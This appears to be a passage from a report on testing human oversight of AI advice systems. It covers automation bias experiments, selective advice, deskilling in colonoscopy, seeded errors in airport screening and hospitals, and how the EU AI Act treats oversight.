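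Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gets 100 of 1,000 scans wrong and marks 200 of its answers "unsure". If 80 of the errors are among those 200, a doctor with time to check only 200 scans could catch most of the errors. If the marks are no better than random, the 200 marked scans contain only about 20 errors, and the other 80 or so go unchecked, marked "sure". Even with good marks, the 20 errors marked "sure" may become harder to catch, because the doctor has a reason to look at them less carefully.

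The highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested shows how a confidence display can fail to help people tell good advice from bad. They marked a word in strong red if the model had given it a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was below about 61%. These probabilities apply to word choice, so a word in a correct argument can be marked because the model might have used "big" instead of "large", while a false argument can have no marked words at all. Participants who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and relied on it less whether it was right or wrong. On the LSAT questions, their confidence also rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice (p = 0.03).

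A number can mislead people as well, as the predicted risks did in the nursing study.

A general warning is easy to add, but it doesn't tell the overseer which answers to doubt, so its success on the LSAT questions is surprising. It may not be reliable. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even though researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. Bo and colleagues add that people may learn to ignore a warning that appears every time.

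### Asking for the person's own answer first

An overseer who reaches an answer before seeing the advice can compare the two. The order in which people see information also matters in other settings. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced shoppers most when shoppers saw them first, and had much less effect on people who had already read customer reviews.

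*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the trial that *AI Consilium* describes, tested whether physicians should consult an AI before or after giving their own answers. The participants were 70 US physicians, most of them specialists in internal medicine. They worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own diagnosis with theirs. One group could consult the AI from the start. The other group answered first with their usual resources, then gave their answers to the AI. It listed where it agreed and disagreed, and the physicians could then revise their answers.

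The group that answered before seeing the AI's advice scored 75% at first and 82% after seeing it. The group that started with the AI scored 85%, a three-point difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, which matter most for treatment, the group that started with the AI scored significantly higher, by about nine points.

Everett and colleagues did not separate right advice from wrong advice, but they did count how the answer-first physicians' scores on the diagnosis and next steps changed after the advice. The score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, with nearly all the falls being a single point. The AI alone scored 87% in the main results (the abstract gives 90%), so these physicians had few AI mistakes to correct and stood to score much lower if they kept their own answers. People who answered first were also less accurate in the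 experiment by Tejeda and colleagues. Having people answer first seems better suited to work in which the overseer is often right when the system is wrong.

It also gives more protection to people who are confident, whether or not they are right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 decisions in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%, which would turn a 50% chance into 37%. This held after accounting for whether the AI and the participant were right. The study had only 27 participants, and the researchers chose the analysis after the experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

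In their trial, Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced the model anyway. If so, the model's agreement is very little evidence that the physician is right. A design team can avoid this problem by generating the advice before the model receives the person's answer, then showing the advice after the person has answered.

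Other designs make the overseer pause without asking for a full answer. Buçinca and colleagues proposed "cognitive forcing functions", interface changes that push people to think analytically, and *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that these reduced over-reliance. A simple example is delaying the advice. Bo and colleagues made a stronger change by removing the final answer, and their results suggest that this can lead people to leave good advice unused.

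### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

All the designs described so far rely on the overseer to pick out the bad advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, used software to do part of this. Their system helps people predict whether a defendant released before trial will break the terms of release. The person first enters a risk estimate. An existing algorithm calculates its own estimate, and a second model determines whether the person sees it.

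The researchers trained this second model on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment. For each prediction, they knew whether the algorithm's estimate had been closer to what happened than the person's. The model could therefore learn when to give advice, based on the defendant and the two estimates.

They then recruited 1,096 people online, each of whom assessed 50 defendants. Everyone gave an estimate first, and the groups differed in when they saw the algorithm's estimate. The score is one minus the average distance between the final estimate and the outcome, so higher is better. A false alarm is a defendant whom the participant rated above a 30% risk but who kept to the terms, and a miss is one rated at 30% or below who broke them.

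| When participants saw the advice | Score | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 53% | 36% |
| Always | 0.578 | 38% | 42% |
| At random | 0.578 | 39% | 44% |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.622 | 23% | 51% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.653 | 20% | 38% |

The last row is an ideal that no real system could reach, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance. People with the selective system did better than both people who always saw the advice and the algorithm alone, which scored 0.603. However, the algorithm alone did better than people with the selective system on another score that penalises large errors more heavily.

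Selective advice improved decisions but also changed the kind of mistakes participants made. It produced far fewer false alarms than constant advice but more misses, and participants rated more than half of the defendants who broke the terms as low risk. A court that wants to avoid detaining people unnecessarily might accept this trade-off, but a hospital trying not to miss fractures would not.

The published figures imply that the model showed the advice in about 65% of the cases where the algorithm was more accurate than the person, and in about 20% of the cases where it wasn't.

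People were more likely to follow the advice when they saw less of it. When it differed from their own estimate, they adopted it exactly in 74% of cases with the selective system and 31% with constant advice. Scarcity explains part of this difference, because in the group that saw advice at random, people who happened to receive it less often also followed it more. But that group scored no better than the group that always saw advice, so being more willing to follow advice doesn't help much if the advice shown is no better chosen.

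Constant advice had another drawback. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero. People working alone predicted zero 10.5% of the time, and those predictions were unusually accurate. People who always saw the algorithm's estimates almost stopped predicting zero, even in the estimates they made before seeing the advice. People who received selective advice still predicted zero 11% of the time. Noti and Chen conclude that people who always see an algorithm's output may learn to imitate its weaknesses, which would also make them less useful as a check on it.

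People who rate their own expertise highly may react differently from others when an AI sometimes withholds advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. For about half of the participants, the AI withheld advice on two of the eight. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people accepted it. Participants who rated their financial expertise highly accepted it 53% of the time if the AI had earlier withheld advice and 38% if it had not. The other participants accepted it 68% of the time if the AI had withheld advice and 73% if it had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

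All the advice in this experiment was right, so the experiment can't show whether the self-rated experts would also have accepted more wrong advice. Accepting the advice didn't always improve the decision either, because each question had two equally good answers and the AI recommended the one the participant hadn't chosen. The group that always received advice had also seen the AI do this on two earlier questions, where the other group received no advice. Some experts may have stopped listening because the AI kept telling them to change a good answer. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to a lighter mental burden, which is plausible but hard to separate from this explanation.

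Developers of a selective system, which gives advice only on some cases, need a record of what people decided without advice and how those cases turned out. The overseer also has to decide alone when the system gives no advice, so this design makes little sense if the overseer is weak on those cases.

### Training on the system's failures

Training can teach overseers which kinds of cases the system gets wrong. In the earlier example of the doctor reading 1,000 scans, the software was weak on blurred ones. If she had known this and relied on her own judgment for blurred scans and on the software for clear ones, she would have corrected 40 errors instead of 30 and wrongly overruled 30 right answers instead of 40. Few of the other changes are likely to improve both rates, because most don't tell the overseer when to defer.

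Good evidence on this kind of training is scarce. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had received training, and wrong advice still lowered their scores, but they might have done even worse without the training. Cusacovich and colleagues note that recent work suggests language models help doctors more when the doctors are trained in AI or use a workflow built for collaboration. That is a reason to test training, but it doesn't show which training content works.

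*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends that clinicians practise on simulated cases in which the AI's advice is deliberately wrong. It also suggests that they make their own assessment first and stop to think when the advice conflicts with what they see at the bedside. The practice cases should include plenty of correct advice, or trainees may simply learn to overrule the system more often.

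Overseers may also need to learn how good their own judgment is. According to a study by He, a mistaken view of the AI's ability can cause over-reliance, and a mistaken view of one's own ability can cause under-reliance. A doctor who wrongly believes she detects hairline fractures better than the software does would need to see her own results on the cases where they disagreed, because a list of the software's weaknesses won't correct that belief.

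Such training covers only the failures that someone has already found, and it goes out of date when an update changes them.

### Time, workload and authority

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, once alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate. They set a time limit for half the images in each round.

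The AI improved the experts' performance overall and partly offset the drop that time pressure caused when they worked alone. It also led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. These switches were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. The experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when short of time, which helps if the estimate is good but does more damage if it is bad.

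A heavy workload can also make people ignore advice. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using the AI's results because reconciling them with their own was too demanding. They also cite research showing that clinicians accept fewer recommendations when they receive many. Tired people may do whichever takes less effort, so a pathologist might copy a number while a radiologist ignores a result she can't interpret.

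Spending more time on advice is not enough by itself to help people use it well. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people spent much longer on the advice when the final answer was missing, but they did not use it better overall than people who saw only a disclaimer.

None of these experiments varied the overseer's authority, but some effects are easy to predict. If a hospital requires doctors to give a written reason for overruling the software but not for accepting its answer, accepting becomes easier. Doctors will then probably overrule the software less often, both when it is right and when it is wrong. Requiring a reason in both cases would remove the imbalance but would also add paperwork. Testers can compare such rules by randomly assigning doctors to them.

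### Choosing a change after a test

When the correction rate is low, the design team should first find out whether the overseers knew the right answer without the software.

If a doctor often gives up a right answer after seeing wrong advice, it makes sense to try asking for her answer before showing the advice. This is easy to do and keeps her own judgement in view when the advice arrives. If the test already used this order, the next step is to withhold the advice for the kinds of case where she is usually right and the software is usually wrong. If she is usually wrong before she sees the advice, changing the order will do little. She needs help reading the scan, such as an earlier X-ray of the same wrist, more time or a second reader.

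When the wrongful override rate is high, the team should first try showing evidence that the overseer can check in seconds, such as the box around the suspected crack. The team could then show doctors how past disagreements turned out. If the software was usually right, as in the fracture example, the record gives doctors a reason to defer to it more often, though they may also defer when it is wrong. If doctors have stopped reading the advice because there is too much of it, the team should cut the advice that rarely changes a decision.

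After any design change, the team has to measure both the correction rate and the wrongful override rate again on new cases. If the software is right 95% of the time and both kinds of error do equal harm, a rise of only about half a percentage point in the wrongful override rate cancels out a ten-point rise in the correction rate. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the wrongful override rate can rise by about 2.6 points before it cancels out the same gain.

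Small improvements are hard to detect. If doctors correct about 60% of errors, and each version of the screen gets 300 readings with wrong advice, a difference of less than about eight percentage points could be due to chance, even if every reading is independent. The team will therefore learn more from testing one or two large changes than from comparing many small ones, such as different shades of red.

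## How can testing continue once the system is in use?

A test before deployment shows how one group of people worked with one version of the software on one set of cases. The people, software and cases all change, so the result gradually goes out of date.

Improving the software can make human oversight harmful where it used to help. In the invented test of wrist X-rays, the doctors did slightly better than software that was right in 95% of cases. If an update raised its accuracy to 98% and the doctors behaved as before, they would correct 120 errors in 10,000 cases but wrongly overrule 294 right answers, and so do worse than the software alone. The updated software may also make new kinds of errors. Doctors who have learned to double-check for hairline cracks may not notice that the new version misses dislocations.

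The cases can change while the software stays the same. If one of the hospitals starts treating children, its doctors will see growing bones, which are easy to mistake for broken ones. The doctors change too. They may check less carefully after months of correct marks, and if they rely on the marks, they may get worse at reading X-rays themselves.

### Does skill fade with AI assistance?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the researchers could see how doctors who used AI on some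 days performed without it on others.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before they had the software, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections. The patients examined before and after the software arrived differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. Age and sex alone probably don't explain the result, because the fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both. Workload is harder to dismiss, because busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted in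 comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

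| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The difference between the first and last phases could be due to chance in both groups. But the estimate for the experienced doctors is also compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

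The trials also measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after taking the software away, and suggest that any loss may disappear once people stop using AI. The Polish doctors' situation is closer to an overseer's, because an overseer keeps using AI.

Laboratory experiments show that people can do worse soon after losing AI help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading task with 168 participants. People who had used AI solved 76% of the final problems without it, compared with 89% in the control group. They also skipped more problems, so some of the difference may be due to lost motivation. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse after the researchers removed it, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. Neither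 result shows that a skill built up over 20 years fades.

AI may help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but the study included only six doctors.

Since the evidence conflicts, a hospital has to measure how well its own doctors perform without AI. Small checks will detect only large declines in skill, because the Polish study's results were still very uncertain even with 1,443 examinations.

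### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have seeded errors into everyday work for at least two decades. Their method, threat image projection, works as follows:

1. The X-ray machine adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to the image of a real passenger's bag. It does this for about 1% to 4% of bags.
2. The screener presses a button on suspecting a prohibited item.
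3. A message immediately shows whether the machine had added one. If the screener does not respond within a set time, a message reports the miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, explain.
4. If the screener spotted a fake item, the screener checks the bag again without it. If there was no fake item, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.
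5. The system records the hit or miss under the screener's name.

Screeners in the European Union whose hit rate falls below a threshold need extra training. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fake images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a bad one. Their measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, with the rest due to chance. They used a standard formula to predict how it rises with more images:

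new reliability = *kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Here *r* is the current reliability and *k* is the factor by which the number of images per person is multiplied. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. Doubling the number of images would raise the reliability to about 0.82. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory training.

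By the last half-year, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 images. The average hit rate had risen above 90%, so screeners' scores differed less. Screeners may have become more skilled or recognised images they had seen before. Buser and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and they recommend replacing the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

Screeners' scores on the fake images are related to how well they detect real threats. The researchers also used nearly 1,200 of the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of the items. A screener whose hit rate on fake images was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of catching the real item. But hit rates were higher on the fake images than in the covert tests, so a 90% score doesn't mean that a screener would catch 90% of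 real weapons. Some fakes are too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged 34% of the images to have visible flaws or to show unrealistic situations.

The researchers had no data on false alarms. Someone who pressed the button for every bag would get a perfect hit rate. Some versions of the method insert whole prepared images of bags, including harmless ones, so they can also measure false alarms.

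Seeding can also lead screeners to make a new mistake. If almost every weapon they see is fake, they may assume that a bag is safe once the message shows it had no fake item. Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports to keep running covert tests. Their study supports seeding as a way to measure screeners' performance, but it can't show how much seeding improves their attention because it had no comparison group working without fake images.

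A hospital would have trouble scoring individual doctors the way the screeners were scored. If a doctor reads 20 wrist X-rays a week and one in 50 has a seeded error, she sees about ten seeded errors in half a year, compared with the 345 fake images the average screener saw. Forty such doctors together would see about 400, enough to estimate the group's correction rate to within about five percentage points if the readings are independent.

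### The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, helps these institutions to assess their own oversight. Its measures for systems already in use include:

- performance indicators, such as the error detection rate and override frequency, with regular reports to management
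- records and analysis of all overrides
- regular injections of anomalies, with a record of how accurately and quickly operators respond
- periodic tests of how operators decide without the system
- audits of a sample of past decisions, for example 10%, covering different kinds of outcome.

The EDPS states that the checklist is "not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool". The checklist also sets no target for any indicator, so an institution whose staff catch 30% of errors could tick the same boxes as one whose staff catch 90%.

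The measures are more useful together than separately. Ordinary logs don't show what share of the system's errors people catch, because nobody knows which accepted answers were wrong. Anomaly injections and audits can provide this figure, and the tests without the system help explain why it changes. If doctors correct fewer errors than before but still read X-rays as well alone, they are probably deferring more or paying less attention. If their unaided reading has also got worse, they need practice.

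### What a low override rate means

How often people override a system is the easiest indicator to collect, but it can be misleading. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show whether the officers checked each case and agreed, or accepted the recommendations without thinking.

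Suppose two hospitals use different software and each handles 10,000 cases.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 100 | 800 |
| Wrong advice that doctors corrected | 80 | 80 |
| Right advice that doctors overruled | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Right final decisions | 9,960 | 9,260 |

Hospital A has excellent software and attentive doctors. At Hospital B, the doctors let through 720 of the software's 800 errors. The two hospitals' override logs look identical, and examining every override would not distinguish them, because 80 out of 100 were justified at each hospital. The hospitals differ in the cases where doctors accepted the advice.

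To estimate how often its final decisions are wrong, each hospital can draw 500 cases at random and give them to a second doctor, who sees neither the software's marks nor the first doctor's decision. The EDPS recommends this kind of independent assessment for some critical decisions because it keeps the first judgement from influencing the second. When the two doctors disagree with each other or with the software, a specialist or a later scan can establish the correct answer. On average, the sample would contain two wrong final decisions at Hospital A and 37 at Hospital B. Hospital B's sample would also show that its doctors corrected only about four of the 40 software errors.

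Hospital A's sample would contain only about five software errors, too few to show whether its doctors are attentive, so the hospital has to deliberately add errors to find out. Hospital B's review shows that its doctors miss errors but not why, so the hospital should also test how well they read X-rays without the software.

At four minutes a case, the second readings would take about 33 hours, plus the time to settle disagreements. The second doctor may also make the same mistake as the software on a difficult X-ray, and the review would then miss the mistake unless the patient comes back.

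EDPS warns that reviewing a sample of cases finds mistakes only after they have affected people, and that nobody corrects the mistakes outside the sample. Reviewing cases on the same day would at least let a hospital call patients back. The hospital could also review more of the cases where the software is unsure or a mistake would be especially harmful, as long as it reweights the results to match the normal mix of cases.

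A high override rate is also ambiguous. Under the checklist, a system that needs frequent intervention is unfit for use until someone fixes it, but the overseers may be overriding good advice.

### Seeding errors without harming anyone

Missing a fake gun is relatively safe because no real gun is present. In a hospital, the most useful errors to seed are often those where the AI fails to give a warning. If testers remove the AI's correct mark from an X-ray of a broken wrist and the doctor misses the break, the patient may go home without treatment. The EDPS checklist includes anomaly injections only where they don't affect individuals or make operators perform worse. This probably rules out most seeding during real patient care.

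The safest way to keep testing is to use old cases with known outcomes. These can be mixed into a radiologist's long queue of images, where she may not notice that one belongs to a patient treated last year. An emergency doctor sees her patients in person and would notice an old case, so she needs short test sessions instead. The police could hold similar sessions using closed files, since planting a false low-risk score in a real report of domestic violence could leave someone without protection.

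If a hospital still wants to seed errors in real cases, it needs several safeguards:

- The software reveals the seeded error as soon as the doctor decides, and blocks any treatment or discharge until someone has decided again with the real advice.
- A second doctor makes that new decision, because the false advice may still influence the first.
- If the reveal fails, the case goes to a senior doctor automatically.
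- Testers leave out urgent cases, in which even a short delay could do harm.
- Someone outside the department has a list of the seeded cases and can stop the exercise.
- The false advice stays out of patients' records and out of any data used to retrain the software.

The doctors should know that some cases are seeded, as the airport screeners did, but not which ones. Managers should not punish a doctor for missing two errors out of ten, because that could easily be bad luck. They also need to watch the wrongful override rate, because doctors who learn to expect planted errors may start rejecting correct advice. Seeding one case in 50 would raise the share of wrong advice from 5% to about 7%.

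### When to test again

Repeating the hospitals' full test, with its 400 hours of reading, after every small update would be impractical. The checklist includes a new evaluation of oversight whenever the system changes, and an analysis of root causes after failures. A hospital could match the size of the new test to the event:

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| The provider updates the software or changes how readily it flags a fracture | The new version on archived cases, then the doctors if its accuracy or its mix of errors has changed |
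| The screen shows different information or shows it in a different order | The correction rate and wrongful override rate with the new screen |
| The hospital gets new kinds of patients or new X-ray machines | The software and the doctors on those cases |
| Many new doctors join, or doctors get less time per case | The doctors at the current pace of work |
| Doctors correct fewer seeded errors or overrule more right advice | The doctors' unaided reading, then their use of advice |
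| A serious mistake reaches a patient | The software and the doctors on similar cases |
| A year passes without any of these events | A smaller version of the original test |

The hospitals should decide in advance how large a fall in the correction rate triggers a new test. Seeding 400 errors over half a year gives about 67 a month. A group that still corrects 60% of errors, as in the original test, could by chance score from about 48% to 72% in one month. One month at 50% is therefore weak evidence of a decline, though a whole half-year at 50% would be strong evidence.

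No single organisation knows about all of these events. The provider knows when it has changed the software, and the hospital knows about its new patients and busier shifts. If the provider updates the software remotely without telling the hospital, the doctors may work for months with a system that nobody has tested them on.

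## What do laws and technical standards already require?

The EU AI Act requires providers to build systems that people can oversee, and deployers to assign suitable people to oversee them. It does not expressly require either to test whether those people use right advice and reject wrong advice, though it arguably implies such a requirement. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also require human involvement in some AI-driven decisions, but Langer and colleagues describe the rules in such countries as less specific than the European ones.

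### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen" while in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Providers can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

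Article 14 also lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table pairs each ability with something the hospitals in the wrist X-ray example could measure.

| What overseers must be able to do | What a test could measure |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Whether doctors know which kinds of X-ray the software often gets wrong |
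| Remain aware of automation bias | How often doctors give up a right answer after seeing wrong advice |
| Interpret the output correctly | What doctors think a mark or a confidence score means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The correction rate and the wrongful override rate |
| Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | Whether doctors can find and use the stop control in time |

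The Act adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a wanted person's face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work.

A second person helps only if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each would accept 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 9%, but if the same lookalikes fool both of them, they will still accept 30%. The second outcome is plausible because the software picks out faces that look alike. Requiring two confirmations also loses more correct matches. If each person wrongly rejects 5% of these and their mistakes are independent, the pair will reject almost 10%.

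### Does "effectively" imply a test?

Legal scholars Johann Laux of Oxford and Hannah Ruschemeier of Hagen argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act's use of the word "effectively" makes effectiveness the legal standard. If nobody checks whether a measure against automation bias works, they write, the requirement for effective oversight becomes meaningless.

Article 9, on risk management, strengthens their case. It requires providers to test high-risk systems to ensure they meet the requirements in that part of the Act, including Article 14. Providers must also set metrics and thresholds in advance, and a minimum correction rate would fit that description well.

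But a provider could reasonably reply that Article 9 is about testing systems, not people. On this view, it is enough to confirm that the warning appears and the override button works. The phrase "can be effectively overseen" describes a possibility, and Article 14 requires only that overseers are "enabled" to do the listed tasks. The operator in the Tempe crash was able to take over the car at any time. Walter had also asked lawmakers to make the Act require tests of oversight, and they did not.

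The first reading fits the purpose of Article 14 better, since oversight that doesn't work can't reduce any risk. But even that reading requires only some evidence that oversight works, so a provider could offer a small usability study instead of a randomised trial. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test every oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require something so expensive.

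A provider that prefers the narrow reading may not be challenged on it before the product goes on sale. Among the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body. Providers of the other listed systems assess their own compliance.

### Being aware of a bias and resisting it

The Act's wording is weaker on automation bias than on oversight. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the system, but they can be aware of it and still over-rely. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice lowered the scores of even trained physicians.

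Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the Act's awareness requirement as a duty to notify. A provider could put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual and do nothing more. Some of the more promising remedies don't involve awareness. If a hospital gives its doctors fewer X-rays per hour, they may catch more errors without learning anything about their biases. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the Act limits the remedies unnecessarily and should require providers to take measures that make the bias less likely.

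Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the EU AI Act names, and little has been found in its legislative history to explain why. In an opinion, the European Parliament referred to experiments on the dangers of relying on a human in the loop, but the final text does not include this explanation. The Act doesn't mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person.

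This omission gives providers an incentive to make overseers too sceptical. A provider worried about Article 14 could display doubts about the system's reliability next to every recommendation. Overseers would then probably reject more correct advice, harming the deployer and the people affected by the decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier think the omission might be deliberate, because lawmakers may prefer a human mistake to a decision effectively made by a machine. That view is defensible for sentencing, where it matters who decides, but much harder to defend when a doctor overrules a correct diagnosis.

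### The provider, the deployer and the gap between them

The Act mentions automation bias only in its list of the provider's duties. The provider controls some of the known causes, namely the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the others, including workload, training and whether staff have to answer for their decisions.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not define "necessary". Laux and Ruschemeier argue for reading it together with Article 14, which would also require deployers to address automation bias as far as they control its causes. They call this interpretation plausible, but courts don't have to accept it. If a court rejected it, a hospital could buy well-designed software, give each doctor 20 seconds per X-ray and say that automation bias was the provider's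 responsibility, though it would still have to explain how 20 seconds counts as necessary support.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened a related duty in the AI Act. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but they explicitly need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. A course with no exam could satisfy the new duty. The amendment doesn't change the separate requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent.

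The Omnibus also requires the European Commission's guidelines on the Act to cover Article 26. The guidelines could make the division of work much clearer, for example by stating who has to test overseers after a software update.

### Systems that avoid the requirement

Some systems in sensitive areas don't have to meet Article 14. Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. One ground is that the system looks for patterns in decisions people have already made and is not meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.

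For example, software might flag exam grades that are out of line with a teacher's usual marking. The teacher has already graded the exams and can ignore the flags. But if she lowers a grade whenever the software flags it, the software determines the grade, whatever the provider intended. Automation bias can undermine the reason for the exemption, yet the Act's only provision on automation bias doesn't apply to exempt systems. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to consider this bias before claiming the exemption.

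Providers make this assessment themselves, without prior approval. Under the Omnibus, they must still document it and register the system, but they now have to register less information. Authorities can ask to see the assessment.

### Proving that an overseer was biased

If nobody has tested the overseers, it is hard to tell after an accident whether automation bias contributed. A doctor who accepted one wrong mark from the software may have trusted it too much, or may have misread the X-ray. The Spanish study of family doctors showed that doctors often make the same mistakes as the software even when they haven't seen its advice.

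Laux and Ruschemeier point out that showing a bias usually requires evidence from many decisions. Investigators could recreate the working conditions and run an experiment, but this would probably cost too much for a single lawsuit. They expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material and the system's records. For example, if a doctor approved 50 marks in 100 seconds, the time stamps would be strong evidence that she was not checking the marks.

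It is unclear whether courts would find a standardised test of automation bias useful. Psychologists still disagree about how well the Implicit Association Test, which is meant to reveal unconscious prejudice, predicts what people do. A test that plants errors in the software's advice has less of this problem because it measures the behaviour itself. It couldn't prove why a doctor made a particular mistake, but it could show that doctors at her hospital accepted, for example, 70% of the software's errors, and that the hospital knew this and did nothing.

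### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

- Systems on the Annex III list must comply from 2 December 2027. These include systems used in recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing, migration and the courts.
- AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, must comply from 2 August 2028.

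These dates have not changed since. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, a legal note published on 20 November 2026, gives the same dates and stresses that they do not depend on when the standards appear. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged.

Many systems will not have to comply on these dates. If a provider has already put a system on the market, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model once a single copy has been sold. A company that sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 can still sell the same tool in 2030 without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

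The exemption may not last long for software that changes often, since a new model could well count as a significant change. But it gives providers of old systems a reason not to redesign a bad screen, even if overseers using it miss most of the system's errors. A redesign might end the exemption, and the provider would then have to meet all the high-risk requirements.

The Omnibus also makes it easier to run the kind of test Walter wants. Providers of Annex III systems could already test them in real conditions before putting them on the market, subject to safeguards. The amendment extends this option to AI in medical devices and other regulated products. A provider of fracture software could therefore study how emergency doctors use it at work before selling it, but isn't required to do so.

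### The draft standard with a clause on testing

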